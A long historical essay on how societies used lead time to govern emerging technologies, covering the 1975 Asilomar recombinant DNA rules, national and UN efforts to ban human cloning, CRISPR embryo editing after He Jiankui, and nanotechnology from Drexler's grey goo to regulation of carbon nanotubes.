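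Money was not yet a serious obstacle either, because in 1975 the technique had no practical application. But a few weeks before Asilomar, Berg learned to his horror that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly taken out a patent on a key method. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, thinks the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick if the news had come out. Commercial work soon made up at least 95% of recombinant DNA use. In Collingridge's terms, biologists had acted while the technology was still easy to steer, and they had perhaps five years before steering it became much harder.

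The seven-month pause produced an agreement but little knowledge about the risks. When it ended, the organisers wrote that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world. NIH published a proposed plan for a risk-assessment programme only in April 1979, after it had begun to relax the rules. Much of the reassurance about the risks came from years of experiments under containment, which a longer moratorium would have postponed.

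Scientists could probably have reached the agreement in somewhat less time. A British working party, which began in late July 1974 and reported in January 1975, also concluded that containment could control the hazards. Its conclusion was not fully independent, because the biologist Sydney Brenner was involved in both efforts and kept Berg informed. The sixteen months between Asilomar and the guidelines are harder to judge. NIH used them to write stricter rules, which it then spent years loosening, but it also built the review system that let it loosen them in an orderly way.

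### Whether the rules protected anyone

In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) judge that the fears voiced at Asilomar fifty years earlier were "greatly overstated", but they still call the episode a remarkable success. That verdict needs some defence, because rules against an exaggerated danger may have protected nobody, and these rules burdened laboratories. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory built a high-containment facility in Heidelberg that was soon obsolete. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their own contained laboratory was ready.

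The precautions were still reasonable when biologists adopted them. Nobody in 1974 could rule out an infectious product, and the alternative was to find out by releasing one. Since the rules allowed most work to continue and became looser with experience, being too cautious did fairly little harm.

A better reason to count the case as a use of lead time is that the review system outlasted the original fear. Universities still have biosafety committees that review experiments before they start. NIH's *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, including naturally occurring pathogens, and requires less paperwork for low-risk research. The committees would keep a central role, and compliance would still be a condition of funding. Biologists in 1975 may have been wrong about how dangerous their experiments were, but they created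 a review system that others could use for better-established dangers.

### Private firms and the towns around them

The federal guidelines did not bind private companies. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978, including one for a total moratorium. Two got through committee, but none reached the floor. A 1980 bill would only have required people not covered by the NIH rules to notify the government of their work, and it failed too. Most companies complied voluntarily.

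Some towns went further. In June 1976 Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned from a newspaper that Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. The city council halted recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a panel of residents to examine the risks. On the panel's advice, the council then passed an ordinance that banned P4 research and required strict compliance with the NIH guidelines. The ordinance was legally binding, and it later applied to companies as well.

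In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) finds that biotechnology firms around Boston came to prefer places with rules. When Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, one of its executives favoured Cambridge partly because the battle there "has been fought". Biogen helped revise the city's ordinance, which Cambridge had accidentally repealed in 1978. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no academic recombinant DNA work and had never written any rules. The company gave up on the site after facing 200 unconvinced residents, and aldermen who seemed ready to ban the technique.

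Cambridge and Somerville heard the same warning and had the same years to respond. Cambridge used that time because a proposed laboratory forced the city to address the issue early. By 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had recombinant DNA rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology firms in the world. Boston's experience does not prove that companies generally welcome regulation, since California firms often looked for lenient towns.

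### What the organisers left out

Berg later wrote that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). This self-interest probably narrowed the discussion, though self-interest doesn't always lead to bad rules, as DuPont's part in the ozone treaty shows. The historian Charles Weiner complained that the Asilomar conference dealt with "the means, not the ends" of genetic engineering, and excluded human genetic intervention and possible abuses (quoted in GMWatch, 2025). Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists critical of the research, sent an open letter, but none of its members attended.

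*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that such self-regulation secured scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust. The hostile meeting in Somerville fits this view, since an alderman there reminded the scientists how frightened their profession had been a few years earlier. Still, the conference would probably not have agreed on laboratory rules in four days if it had also had to settle the ethics of human engineering.

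The omission of biological weapons was more serious. Baltimore told the participants that recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, and that the meeting was not designed to deal with that issue. One working group had wanted the final statement to urge a treaty against military use. The Soviet Union had already started a secret programme to make weapons with the technique, and Cobb reports that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

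This makes it hard to say when recombinant DNA could first do serious harm. The accident that people feared in 1974 never happened, but the lead time before deliberate misuse was already running out by the time of the conference. A stronger statement would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which prohibits such weapons, came into force a month after the conference, and the programme continued even though the Soviet Union was a party to it.

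### The anniversary meeting

In February 2025 about 300 people from 25 countries attended another meeting at Asilomar to discuss pathogens and biological weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms, and public involvement. They produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of the participants.

Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) contrasts the outcomes of the two meetings. In 1975 scientists committed themselves to restraint, and NIH could turn that commitment into conditions for everyone it funded. The 2025 meeting produced an entreaty asking other people to act, which gave regulators no promise to enforce. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2025 meeting, because the 1975 meeting had a single limited aim that a vote could settle. The 2025 participants covered far more, including biological weapons, which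 the 1975 meeting had avoided, though they hardly discussed experiments that make viruses more dangerous and did not debate the genetic modification of human embryos.

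## Human cloning and embryo editing: national bans without a treaty

The Asilomar organisers left human genetic engineering off their agenda in 1975. Governments had to take up the related question of human cloning in February 1997, when researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep. Dolly, born the previous July, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's cell, and the same method might work in people.

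### How cloning works, and why it usually fails

Researchers can clone an animal by somatic cell nuclear transfer. They remove the nucleus, which holds nearly all of the DNA, from an egg and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell from the animal they want to copy. They then stimulate the egg to divide as a fertilised egg would. In reproductive cloning, they place the resulting embryo in a surrogate mother. In research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, they take stem cells from the embryo after several days instead of starting a pregnancy.

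The Roslin team fused 277 eggs with udder cells, which produced 29 embryos good enough to transfer and one lamb. Most attempts fail because the DNA of an adult cell carries chemical marks that switch off the genes the cell does not need. The egg has to clear these marks quickly. If it clears only some, the clone tends to be miscarried or to die soon after birth.

Anyone trying to clone a person in 1997 would have needed hundreds of donated eggs and a dozen or more surrogate mothers, with no assurance of a healthy child. Philosophers and lawyers disagreed about whether cloning a person was wrong in itself, but according to *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017), both sides mostly accepted that trying it would be unethical while it was so dangerous. The low success rate therefore gave governments time to act, though nobody knew then how much.

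### National laws came quickly

Some countries had prohibited human cloning before Dolly. Germany banned it in 1990, and a 1992 Austrian law ruled it out by implication. In January 1998, less than a year after Dolly was announced, the Council of Europe adopted a protocol that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another. The protocol binds only states that ratify it, and by Langlois's count 23 of the Council's 47 members had done so.

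Pattinson and Caulfield (2004), in *Variations and voids*, surveyed thirty countries and found no two with identical rules. Twenty-three had passed legislation. Australia, Canada and France prohibited both reproductive and non-reproductive cloning, while Belgium prohibited only reproductive cloning. China had no statute, but its ministerial regulations also prohibited only reproductive cloning. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, an undated list by an American advocacy group, puts the number of countries with a formal ban at about 46, less than a quarter of the world's total.

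*Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research* (Isasi, Knoppers and colleagues, 2004) attributes the bans both to Dolly and to people who announced that they would clone a human being, among them the Raelians, a religious sect, and the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori. None of them ever produced evidence of a clone, but legislators took them seriously.

Britain's experience suggests that a ban needs little time. British officials had assumed that a 1990 law on embryos covered cloning. As *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* recounts, an anti-abortion group, the Pro-Life Alliance, asked the courts to declare that it did not. The High Court agreed in November 2001, and Parliament passed a short act banning reproductive cloning less than three weeks later. Higher courts then ruled that the 1990 law did cover cloned embryos.

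The United States had the same warning, and a congressman introduced the first bill in early March 1997, days after the news. The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* reports that neither it nor the bills that followed became federal law. Some states have their own bans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical treatments, has maintained since 1998 that nobody may attempt human cloning without its permission. Nearly everyone in Congress opposed cloned babies, but members could not agree on research cloning, and the talks at the United Nations later failed over the same disagreement.

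### The UN talks of 2001–2005

In 2001, France and Germany proposed a UN treaty that would ban only reproductive cloning. Both had outlawed research cloning at home, but they knew other governments wanted to allow it, so they left that question for later. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* explains that they saw the treaty as a precedent and a structure for addressing harder questions in human genetics.

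The United States, Spain and the Vatican, which has observer status, wanted a ban on both reproductive and research cloning. Supporters of a full ban worried that a treaty forbidding only reproductive cloning would implicitly endorse research cloning. Countries that allowed research cloning, such as Britain, could not sign a treaty that prohibited it. By autumn 2002 about 40 countries backed the full ban, enough to block a consensus. *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* (Arsanjani, 2006) lists ten states that had sponsored the Franco-German resolution and later opposed its approach. Early in 2003 the German parliament instructed Germany's delegation to change its position.

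Both sides hardened as the talks went on. Belgium and others now wanted the treaty to affirm research cloning explicitly, and scientific organisations began to lobby for it. Drug companies were filing stem cell patents. Embryo research had become an issue in American elections, and Arsanjani notes that American scientists feared falling behind after a cloning breakthrough in South Korea in 2004. (Investigators later found that the Korean team had fabricated its results.)

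On 6 November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 for an Iranian motion to suspend the talks until 2005. Most European governments voted for the delay, including several that banned research cloning at home, because they expected little from a negotiation whose purpose was in dispute.

After that vote a binding treaty had almost no chance, and diplomats turned to a declaration. The General Assembly adopted it on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life, so each government can decide what that covers. Canada, Denmark and France voted against it, although all three prohibited both kinds of cloning at home.

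More time would probably not have saved the treaty. Countries were probably closest to agreeing on a narrow ban in 2001, before research cloning had attracted patents and lobbyists and become an issue in American party politics. This fits Collingridge's view that a technology gets harder to control as interests form around it, although the interests here formed around research cloning, which the proposed treaty did not cover.

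### UNESCO tries again

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, reopened the question in 2008, when its director-general asked the agency's committee of independent bioethics experts whether the world needed a binding convention after all. Langlois, who attended several of the meetings that followed, reports that a working group recommended a convention that year. In 2009, after a cool reception, the group decided that a convention would be premature and proposed more dialogue. In 2010 it went back to recommending a convention or a moratorium.

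The experts could only make recommendations, and a second committee, of government representatives, made the decision. The American delegation was perplexed to see the idea of a convention "back on the table". Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were. One of the experts asked why these governments thought a convention premature in 2010 when they had thought one timely in 2001. Some developing countries wanted a convention because they had no cloning laws and little capacity to write them.

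In 2011 the experts themselves split, and their chair refused to put the matter to a vote because the committee had always worked by consensus. UNESCO dropped the subject. The experts took it up again in 2014, and their report the following year listed a binding ban on reproductive cloning first among its recommended actions. This time the government representatives called the advice "pertinent and timely". But nobody began drafting the ban, and the experts' programme for 2016–2017 did not mention cloning.

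The chair thought agreement impossible because the dispute was really about the moral status of the embryo. Langlois puts more weight on procedure. Insisting on unanimity gave every member a veto, and the 2011 public session on cloning lasted little more than an hour. Langlois recommends workshops, shared examples of national law and voluntary pledges, which might or might not lead to a treaty.

Better meetings could certainly have helped countries that wanted a model law, but the procedural explanation fits the UN talks less well. Delegates there had more than three years and a clear draft mandate, and still failed because they disagreed about embryos. By 2015, governments had had eighteen years since Dolly, yet the only binding international rules against cloning people were the Council of Europe's protocol and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which applies only within EU law.

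### Why nobody has cloned a person

Lin (2026) confirms in *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* that there is still no evidence that anyone has cloned a human being. Law, professional disapproval, technical risk and lack of demand could each help explain this, but their effects are hard to separate because each makes cloning less likely.

Law alone cannot explain why no one is known to have cloned a person. Most countries had no formal ban when the Raelians and Antinori announced their plans, and neither cared much about the opinion of other scientists. If cloning a person had been easy, one of them might well have done it.

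The evidence from monkeys suggests that cloning a human was very hard. Researchers failed for two decades to clone a monkey by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. In January 2018 Qiang Sun and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Shanghai reported the first success, two long-tailed macaques. They had treated the eggs with substances that help remove chemical marks on the DNA. Using cells from a fetus, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogates and got two healthy monkeys. Using cells from an adult, they transferred 181 embryos into 42 surrogates and got two infants, which both soon died.

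Copying a living adult would require the second procedure, which produced no survivors. In 2024 Sun and collaborators reported a cloned rhesus macaque that had lived for more than two years. Their method was even more elaborate, because they gave the cloned embryo the outer layer of an ordinary embryo so that a normal placenta would form.

These results weakened the technical barrier without removing it. Teams able to do such work belong to institutes with funders, ethics committees and reputations, so laws and professional norms can restrain them. People outside such institutions may not care about the norms, but they lack the skill. Demand is also low, because infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, and few would need cloning to have a child. Technical difficulty probably did most to prevent human cloning in the early years, when would-be cloners were most vocal, and the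 other restraints have mattered more as the technique has improved.

Editing the genes of embryos is a way to check this. The moral objections and many of the laws are similar to those for human cloning, but the procedure is far easier.

### From the 2015 statement to the edited twins

Researchers turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012. It uses a guide molecule to bring a cutting protein to a chosen stretch of DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable a gene or copy in a new sequence. Doctors already use CRISPR on patients' body cells, whose DNA does not pass to their children. An edit to an embryo would normally also end up in the resulting person's eggs or sperm, so this is called heritable or germline editing.

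The injection can take place during ordinary IVF. The biotech entrepreneur Lucas Harrington estimated in 2024 that it might cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Doing it safely is harder, because CRISPR may cut in the wrong place or edit only some of an embryo's cells, which is known as mosaicism. A clinic can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo, so it cannot tell whether the rest are sound.

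The first warning came in 1997, long before CRISPR, when the Council of Europe's convention on biomedicine prohibited any intervention meant to change the genome of a person's descendants. The warning about CRISPR in particular came in 2015, after Chinese researchers edited human embryos that could not have developed into babies. That December, American, British and Chinese scientific academies convened an international summit in Washington. Its organisers said in a closing statement that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They also asked the academies to set up an ongoing international forum.

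In November 2018, just before the second summit, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos that became twin girls, Lulu and Nana. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers in the trial had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the editing exposed the girls to unnecessary risks. A third edited child was born later.

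Counting from the 2015 summit, the lead time was three years. Those years produced a shared position among leading scientists, several long reports on ethics and a second summit. In the United States, Congress also made a binding rule in December 2015 by adding a passage to the federal spending law that stops the FDA from considering any trial with edited embryos. Many other countries had rules of some kind. A policy survey summarised in the Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) found relevant laws, guidelines or codes in 96 of 106 countries.

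China's health ministry had prohibited the genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction in 2003, but the prohibition carried no criminal penalty. There was also no international register of planned experiments and no agreed place to report a suspicious one, so the several American scientists who learned of He Jiankui's intentions beforehand either kept quiet or tried to talk him out of it. A working cloning treaty might have provided some of these safeguards, as France and Germany had hoped, though it would not have covered editing.

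He Jiankui and two collaborators also forged ethics documents, according to USC's *Build-A-Baby*. A stricter review process might have caught the forgery, but the 2015 statement provided no way to detect it. The arguments against what he did improved between 2016 and 2018, but he would have met nearly the same obstacles had he acted two years earlier.

### What the scandal changed

A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice in December 2019, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. This partly supports Dickinson's view that general law already covers most misuse of new technology, since the offence was not specific to genetics. But the court acted after the children were born, and it could not undo the edits.

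China then amended its criminal law to make implanting an edited or cloned human embryo a specific crime, with effect from March 2021. The World Health Organization set up an expert committee within weeks of He's announcement. By July 2021 the WHO had a register of trials and a set of recommendations, including a way to report suspected abuses, but none of this binds governments. In under three years, a visible scandal had produced some of what the summit's organisers lacked in 2018, but it had not led to a treaty.

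In March 2019 eighteen scientists, including some of CRISPR's inventors, called for a moratorium instead. They proposed that governments publicly commit to allowing no clinical use of heritable genome editing for about five years (Reints, 2019, *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing*). Governments made no such joint commitment, and the five years would have ended in 2024. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium, and they repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

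New proposals were still appearing in 2026. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, Knoepfler (2026) proposes letting laboratories edit embryos but temporarily halting any use of edited embryos in pregnancy. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) argue against heritable editing for at least ten more years, citing little medical need, unproven safety and unsettled ethics.

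Their point about medical need is a strong argument for waiting. Couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually screen their IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing would mainly help the rare couples whose every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. Perhaps 200 couples in India are in this position because of one blood disorder, and thousands in sub-Saharan Africa because of sickle cell disease. A ten-year delay would harm these families, but it would do far less harm overall than a delay in treating a common illness.

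After the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, NIH could enforce the new rules through its grants. It cannot do the same for embryo editing, because for three decades Congress has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Opponents of embryo research wanted that ban, but it also removed the government's most convenient way to supervise the work.

The effect is visible in an experiment that Dieter Egli and colleagues at Columbia University made public in 2026. They used base editing, a newer form of CRISPR that changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, on one-cell human embryos not intended for pregnancy. The money came from a Czech research institute, a New York foundation, a Korean fund and the genetic-testing company Genomic Prediction. University committees reviewed the work, as they generally do, but no law required them to, according to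 Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

The Columbia team found no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities in the edited embryos, an improvement on older CRISPR methods. Most of the embryos were still mosaic, and embryos stopped developing when the researchers delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein. Egli and colleagues call clinical use premature. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, San Diego, said that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities and that the team may have broken it.

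### Companies enter

For several years after He's conviction, hardly anyone openly proposed making edited babies. In 2025, the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about Manhattan Project, the first company to announce such plans publicly. It later became Manhattan Genomics and closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders. Tie then started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and within the law. It hopes to show that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*).

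Preventive, which Harrington co-founded, is better funded. It raised $30 million, the largest known investment in the field, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *A third start-up joins the race to create ethically-acceptable CRISPR babies* (2025). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was working towards a first edited baby and might experiment abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates. The company denies this and says it does only preclinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*. He Jiankui, now out of prison, has also vowed to resume his work.

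Estimates of how soon someone could try again differ by a factor of ten and tend to suit the speaker's purposes. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, said that a well-funded team could "probably get this done" abroad in 12 to 24 months. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who later became an adviser to Preventive, thought the technology was three to five years from clinical use. The three organisations behind the ten-year moratorium think it would take much more than a decade to understand the risks. They were considering how soon anyone could justify trying, while Berry was considering how soon someone could do it at all, as He Jiankui did without waiting for the risks to be understood.

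No country allows heritable editing and 70 have laws against it, according to The Guardian (2026). That may not be enough, because the companies are interested in other jurisdictions and can look for one where the prohibition is vague or the regulator is weak. No international body could stop them. Private contracts help a little. The Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and a related method, forbids its licensees to use them for heritable changes.

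The American spending provision remains one of the most effective barriers because it closes the largest market. Hurlbut, the critic of Asilomar's self-regulation, told Undark that the provision had "held a line" and allowed time to discuss whether the ban should be permanent. He also thinks those discussions have "quite a ways to go" and that scientists are losing interest in them.

The evidence on public opinion supports him. In 2024 the Dutch DNA Dialogues consortium reviewed ten years of surveys, interviews and focus groups on heritable editing. The participants were disproportionately white and highly educated, and researchers often asked which uses people approved of without asking why. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities everywhere favoured editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease, but majorities in 16 of them called research on gene editing a misuse of technology.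 The 2015 statement made broad agreement a condition of going ahead, and that agreement is hardly closer now than it was then.

Congress has to renew the provision every year. Before it closed, Manhattan Genomics said it was campaigning to revise the provision, and people at the Berkeley meeting talked about removing it. If Congress left the provision out of a single spending law, the FDA could begin considering applications.

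## Nanotechnology: early attention, late rules

Several governments banned human cloning within a few years of hearing about Dolly. For nanotechnology, they paid for safety reviews, ethics research and public forums while few products were on sale, but wrote most of the binding rules much later.

People used "nanotechnology" to mean two very different things. One is molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build objects atom by atom. Nobody has made such a machine. The other is engineered nanomaterials, which are particles, tubes and coatings between about 1 and 100 nanometres across in at least one direction. (A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick.) Companies have sold products containing these materials since the early 2000s. In *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering preferred the plural "nanotechnologies" because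 they thought the various activities shared only their tiny scale.

### Drexler's assemblers

The American engineer Eric Drexler described molecular manufacturing in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", devices that would position molecules so that they reacted exactly where a designer wanted. A single assembler could make only a speck of material, so he expected assemblers to begin by copying themselves. If each copy took a thousand seconds, the number of assemblers would double 36 times in ten hours, growing from one to more than 68 billion.

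Drexler saw that such growth could also be a disaster. In a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the subject, he warned that artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This scenario became known as grey goo. Drexler thought such replicators could be impossible to stop, "at least if we make no preparation".

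The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded, did most of the preparation. Its members discussed regulation throughout the 1990s and held a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced the first public version of the resulting rules. The central rule was that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Engineers could comply by making replicators depend on a fuel not found in nature, much as the biologists at Asilomar had relied on bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

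Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006) was the sixth draft of the guidelines, reached by April 2006. An earlier revision invited companies to score their own compliance. Foresight had no grants to withhold from companies that scored badly, whereas NIH could cut off funding to a laboratory that ignored its rules on recombinant DNA.

Chemists meanwhile disputed whether assemblers were possible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presents an exchange between Drexler and Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that there was no room for the fingers and atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers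 and that enzymes already build molecules precisely. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said he meant a dry, mechanical factory, but Smalley doubted that pushing two molecules together would produce the intended reaction. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of frightening children.

Neither Drexler nor Smalley had an experiment that could settle whether Drexler's machine was possible. A writer in The New Atlantis argued that no scientific case against Drexler's ideas had held up since he set them out rigorously. That is a weak defence of a machine nobody has built, though Smalley had not proved it impossible either.

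Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study whether molecular self-assembly was feasible. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the council replied in part that manufacturers use self-assembly every day, for example when they crystallise or polymerise a material. It was cautious about more ambitious systems. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the council described the theoretical studies as "visionary engineering analysis", found the reliability of such manufacturing very hard to predict, and recommended experiments.

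### Judging preparation for something that has not arrived

Forty years after Drexler's warning, assemblers still do not exist, so the lack of accidents is not evidence that the guidelines work. Early theoretical work on AI safety had the same problem. One can still ask whether the guidelines would help if assemblers were built.

By 2004 the Foresight Institute had concluded that molecular manufacturing could do without self-replication or general-purpose assemblers. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, another advocacy group, pointed out that a grey goo machine would have to move around, protect itself with a shell, carry its own blueprints and computer, digest whatever it found, and build copies of itself from the result, all in one small package. A machine fixed to a factory bench needs few of these capabilities, so grey goo would be difficult to make by accident, though someone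 might still make it on purpose.

This knowledge is useful and took few resources to produce. The guidelines are less useful, because their details depend on machines that nobody has designed. Extra time has not helped much either, since most of this thinking was finished by 2006. If assemblers had arrived in 2010, society would have been about as prepared as it is now.

### The 2003 Act

The vision of molecular manufacturing also helped raise money for other research. The New Atlantis notes that senators spoke of building things atom by atom, while virtually all the federal money went to more ordinary nanoscale science. The Clinton administration had started the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates this research across agencies. *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) reports that federal nanotechnology spending rose from $116 million in 1997 to $960 million in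 2004. By 2003 at least 30 countries had their own programmes, and American officials worried about falling behind.

Officials also worried about public opposition, which had already hurt nuclear power and genetically modified crops. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that self-replicating machines might threaten human survival. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* depicted nanotechnology out of control, and in 2003 the ETC Group, a campaign organisation, suggested that nanomaterials might be the next asbestos.

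Congress responded to both worries in the same law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). It directed the president to speed up the deployment of nanotechnology in the private sector. It also required research into ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Federally funded research centres had to include this research in their work. The act also provided for citizens' panels, a study of self-replicating machines and their release into nature, and an American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center to identify problems and recommend ways to prevent them.

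Fisher and Mahajan think the Act could have marked a radical change, because it let social concerns influence technical work still under way. They also think Congress never resolved the conflict between speed and caution. The wording favours speed, since agencies had to integrate the two kinds of research only "insofar as possible". The Act also gave them no new power to restrict a material.

The funding fits the same pattern. The Act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. The EPA, which was responsible for regulating chemicals, was to get about $25 million, or 0.7%, the smallest budget of the five. Other agencies could also pay for safety research, so the EPA's share understates the total available for safety. Six days after the president signed the Act, Philip Bond, a senior Commerce Department official, said the government must address legitimate ethical issues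 early "as a business proposition". Self-interest had helped the ozone treaty because DuPont stood to gain from a strict rule, but nanotechnology companies mainly stood to gain from public confidence, which they could get without strict rules.

In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering concentrated on a more immediate danger. In a July 2004 report, they called for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles and recommended rules to control exposure. They advised regulators to treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, even if the same chemical was already on sale in larger particles. The advice was early and specific, and most of it did not depend on guesses about future machines.

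### Long nanotubes in mice

Carbon nanotubes were an obvious candidate for the research the British report recommended. A nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a cylinder, and a multi-walled nanotube has several cylinders nested inside one another. Nanotubes are very strong, and some are long, thin and stiff, like asbestos fibres. Asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the thin lining around the lungs and other organs.

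In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh tested whether nanotubes of this shape also act like asbestos. They injected some mice with long multi-walled nanotubes, some with short or tangled ones, and others with long or short asbestos fibres for comparison. They injected the abdomen because its lining resembles the one around the lungs and is easier to reach.

The long nanotubes quickly caused inflammation and then granulomas, lumps of tissue that form as the body tries to wall off an irritant. Long asbestos did the same, while short asbestos and short or tangled nanotubes did not, according to *Asbestos-like nanotubes* in Science News. *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium* (Donaldson, Murphy and colleagues, 2010), a review by members of the same group, adds that the long tubes caused at least as much inflammation and scarring as long asbestos.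 Six months after an injection of only 10 micrograms, mice given long tubes had large granulomas on the diaphragm. Dense clumps of tangled tubes caused hardly any reaction.

Donaldson and colleagues explain the difference by how the body clears particles:

1. Fluid carries small particles out of the abdomen through pores in the diaphragm less than 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. Long fibres get stuck at the pores and accumulate there.
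2. Macrophages, immune cells that swallow foreign material, try to engulf the trapped fibres. They cannot enclose a tube longer than about 15 micrometres.
3. The failed attempt causes inflammation, and because the fibre stays where it is, the inflammation continues and damages the lining.

They believe the same thing happens in the chest, where similar pores drain the space around the lungs.

The experiment did not test two steps that would be necessary for nanotubes to cause cancer in people. Enough inhaled tubes would have to travel from the lungs to the lining, and the inflammation would then have to turn into cancer. National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos* reported that nobody yet knew whether either would happen. Andrew Maynard, a co-author of the study, still called it a "wakeup call" in a release from the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, *Carbon Nanotubes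 That Look Like Asbestos, Behave Like Asbestos* (2008). The result also suggested that manufacturers could avoid the danger by making short tubes.

Other researchers studied the missing steps over the next eight years. In 2009 James Bonner's team at North Carolina State University found that nanotubes inhaled by mice reached the region where mesothelioma starts. Chemistry World's *Carbon nanotubes found to accumulate in the same region of the lungs* quotes Bonner saying there was no evidence of cancer. In 2014 *The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection* reported tumours in 40–100% of rats in the groups injected with one or five billion nanotubes. The researchers warned that regulators could not use these figures to estimate the risk to people, because nobody knew how much a rat would have to inhale to get the same dose. In 2016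 Japanese researchers reported lung tumours in rats that had inhaled one type of multi-walled nanotube for most of their lives.

### What regulators did

The British and US governments first set up voluntary schemes for companies to report which nanomaterials they made, but few companies took part, Maynard told Van Noorden in *Mouse study confirms long straight nanofibres could pose a health risk*. Toxicologists therefore did not know which types of nanotube were in products or whether those were the dangerous ones.

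The EU's first substantial binding rules for nanomaterials were in a 2009 cosmetics regulation, which since July 2013 has required companies to mark nanomaterials on the list of ingredients. In the United States, the EPA used its existing powers over new chemicals to issue rules in 2010 that require companies to notify the agency before using particular carbon nanotubes in new ways. A broader American rule followed in 2017, but it only required companies to report what they already knew about their nanoscale materials. In 2018 the EU amended its general chemicals law to require separate safety information on nanoscale forms of a substance. The requirement took effect in January 2020, more than fifteen years after the two British academies had recommended something close to it.

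The EU took longer still with long nanotubes. The *Justification Document for the Selection of a CoRAP Substance*, from the EU's chemicals agency (ECHA), records that the EU had no common hazard classification for multi-walled nanotubes when German regulators selected them for closer evaluation. One registration listed only eye and airway irritation as hazards.

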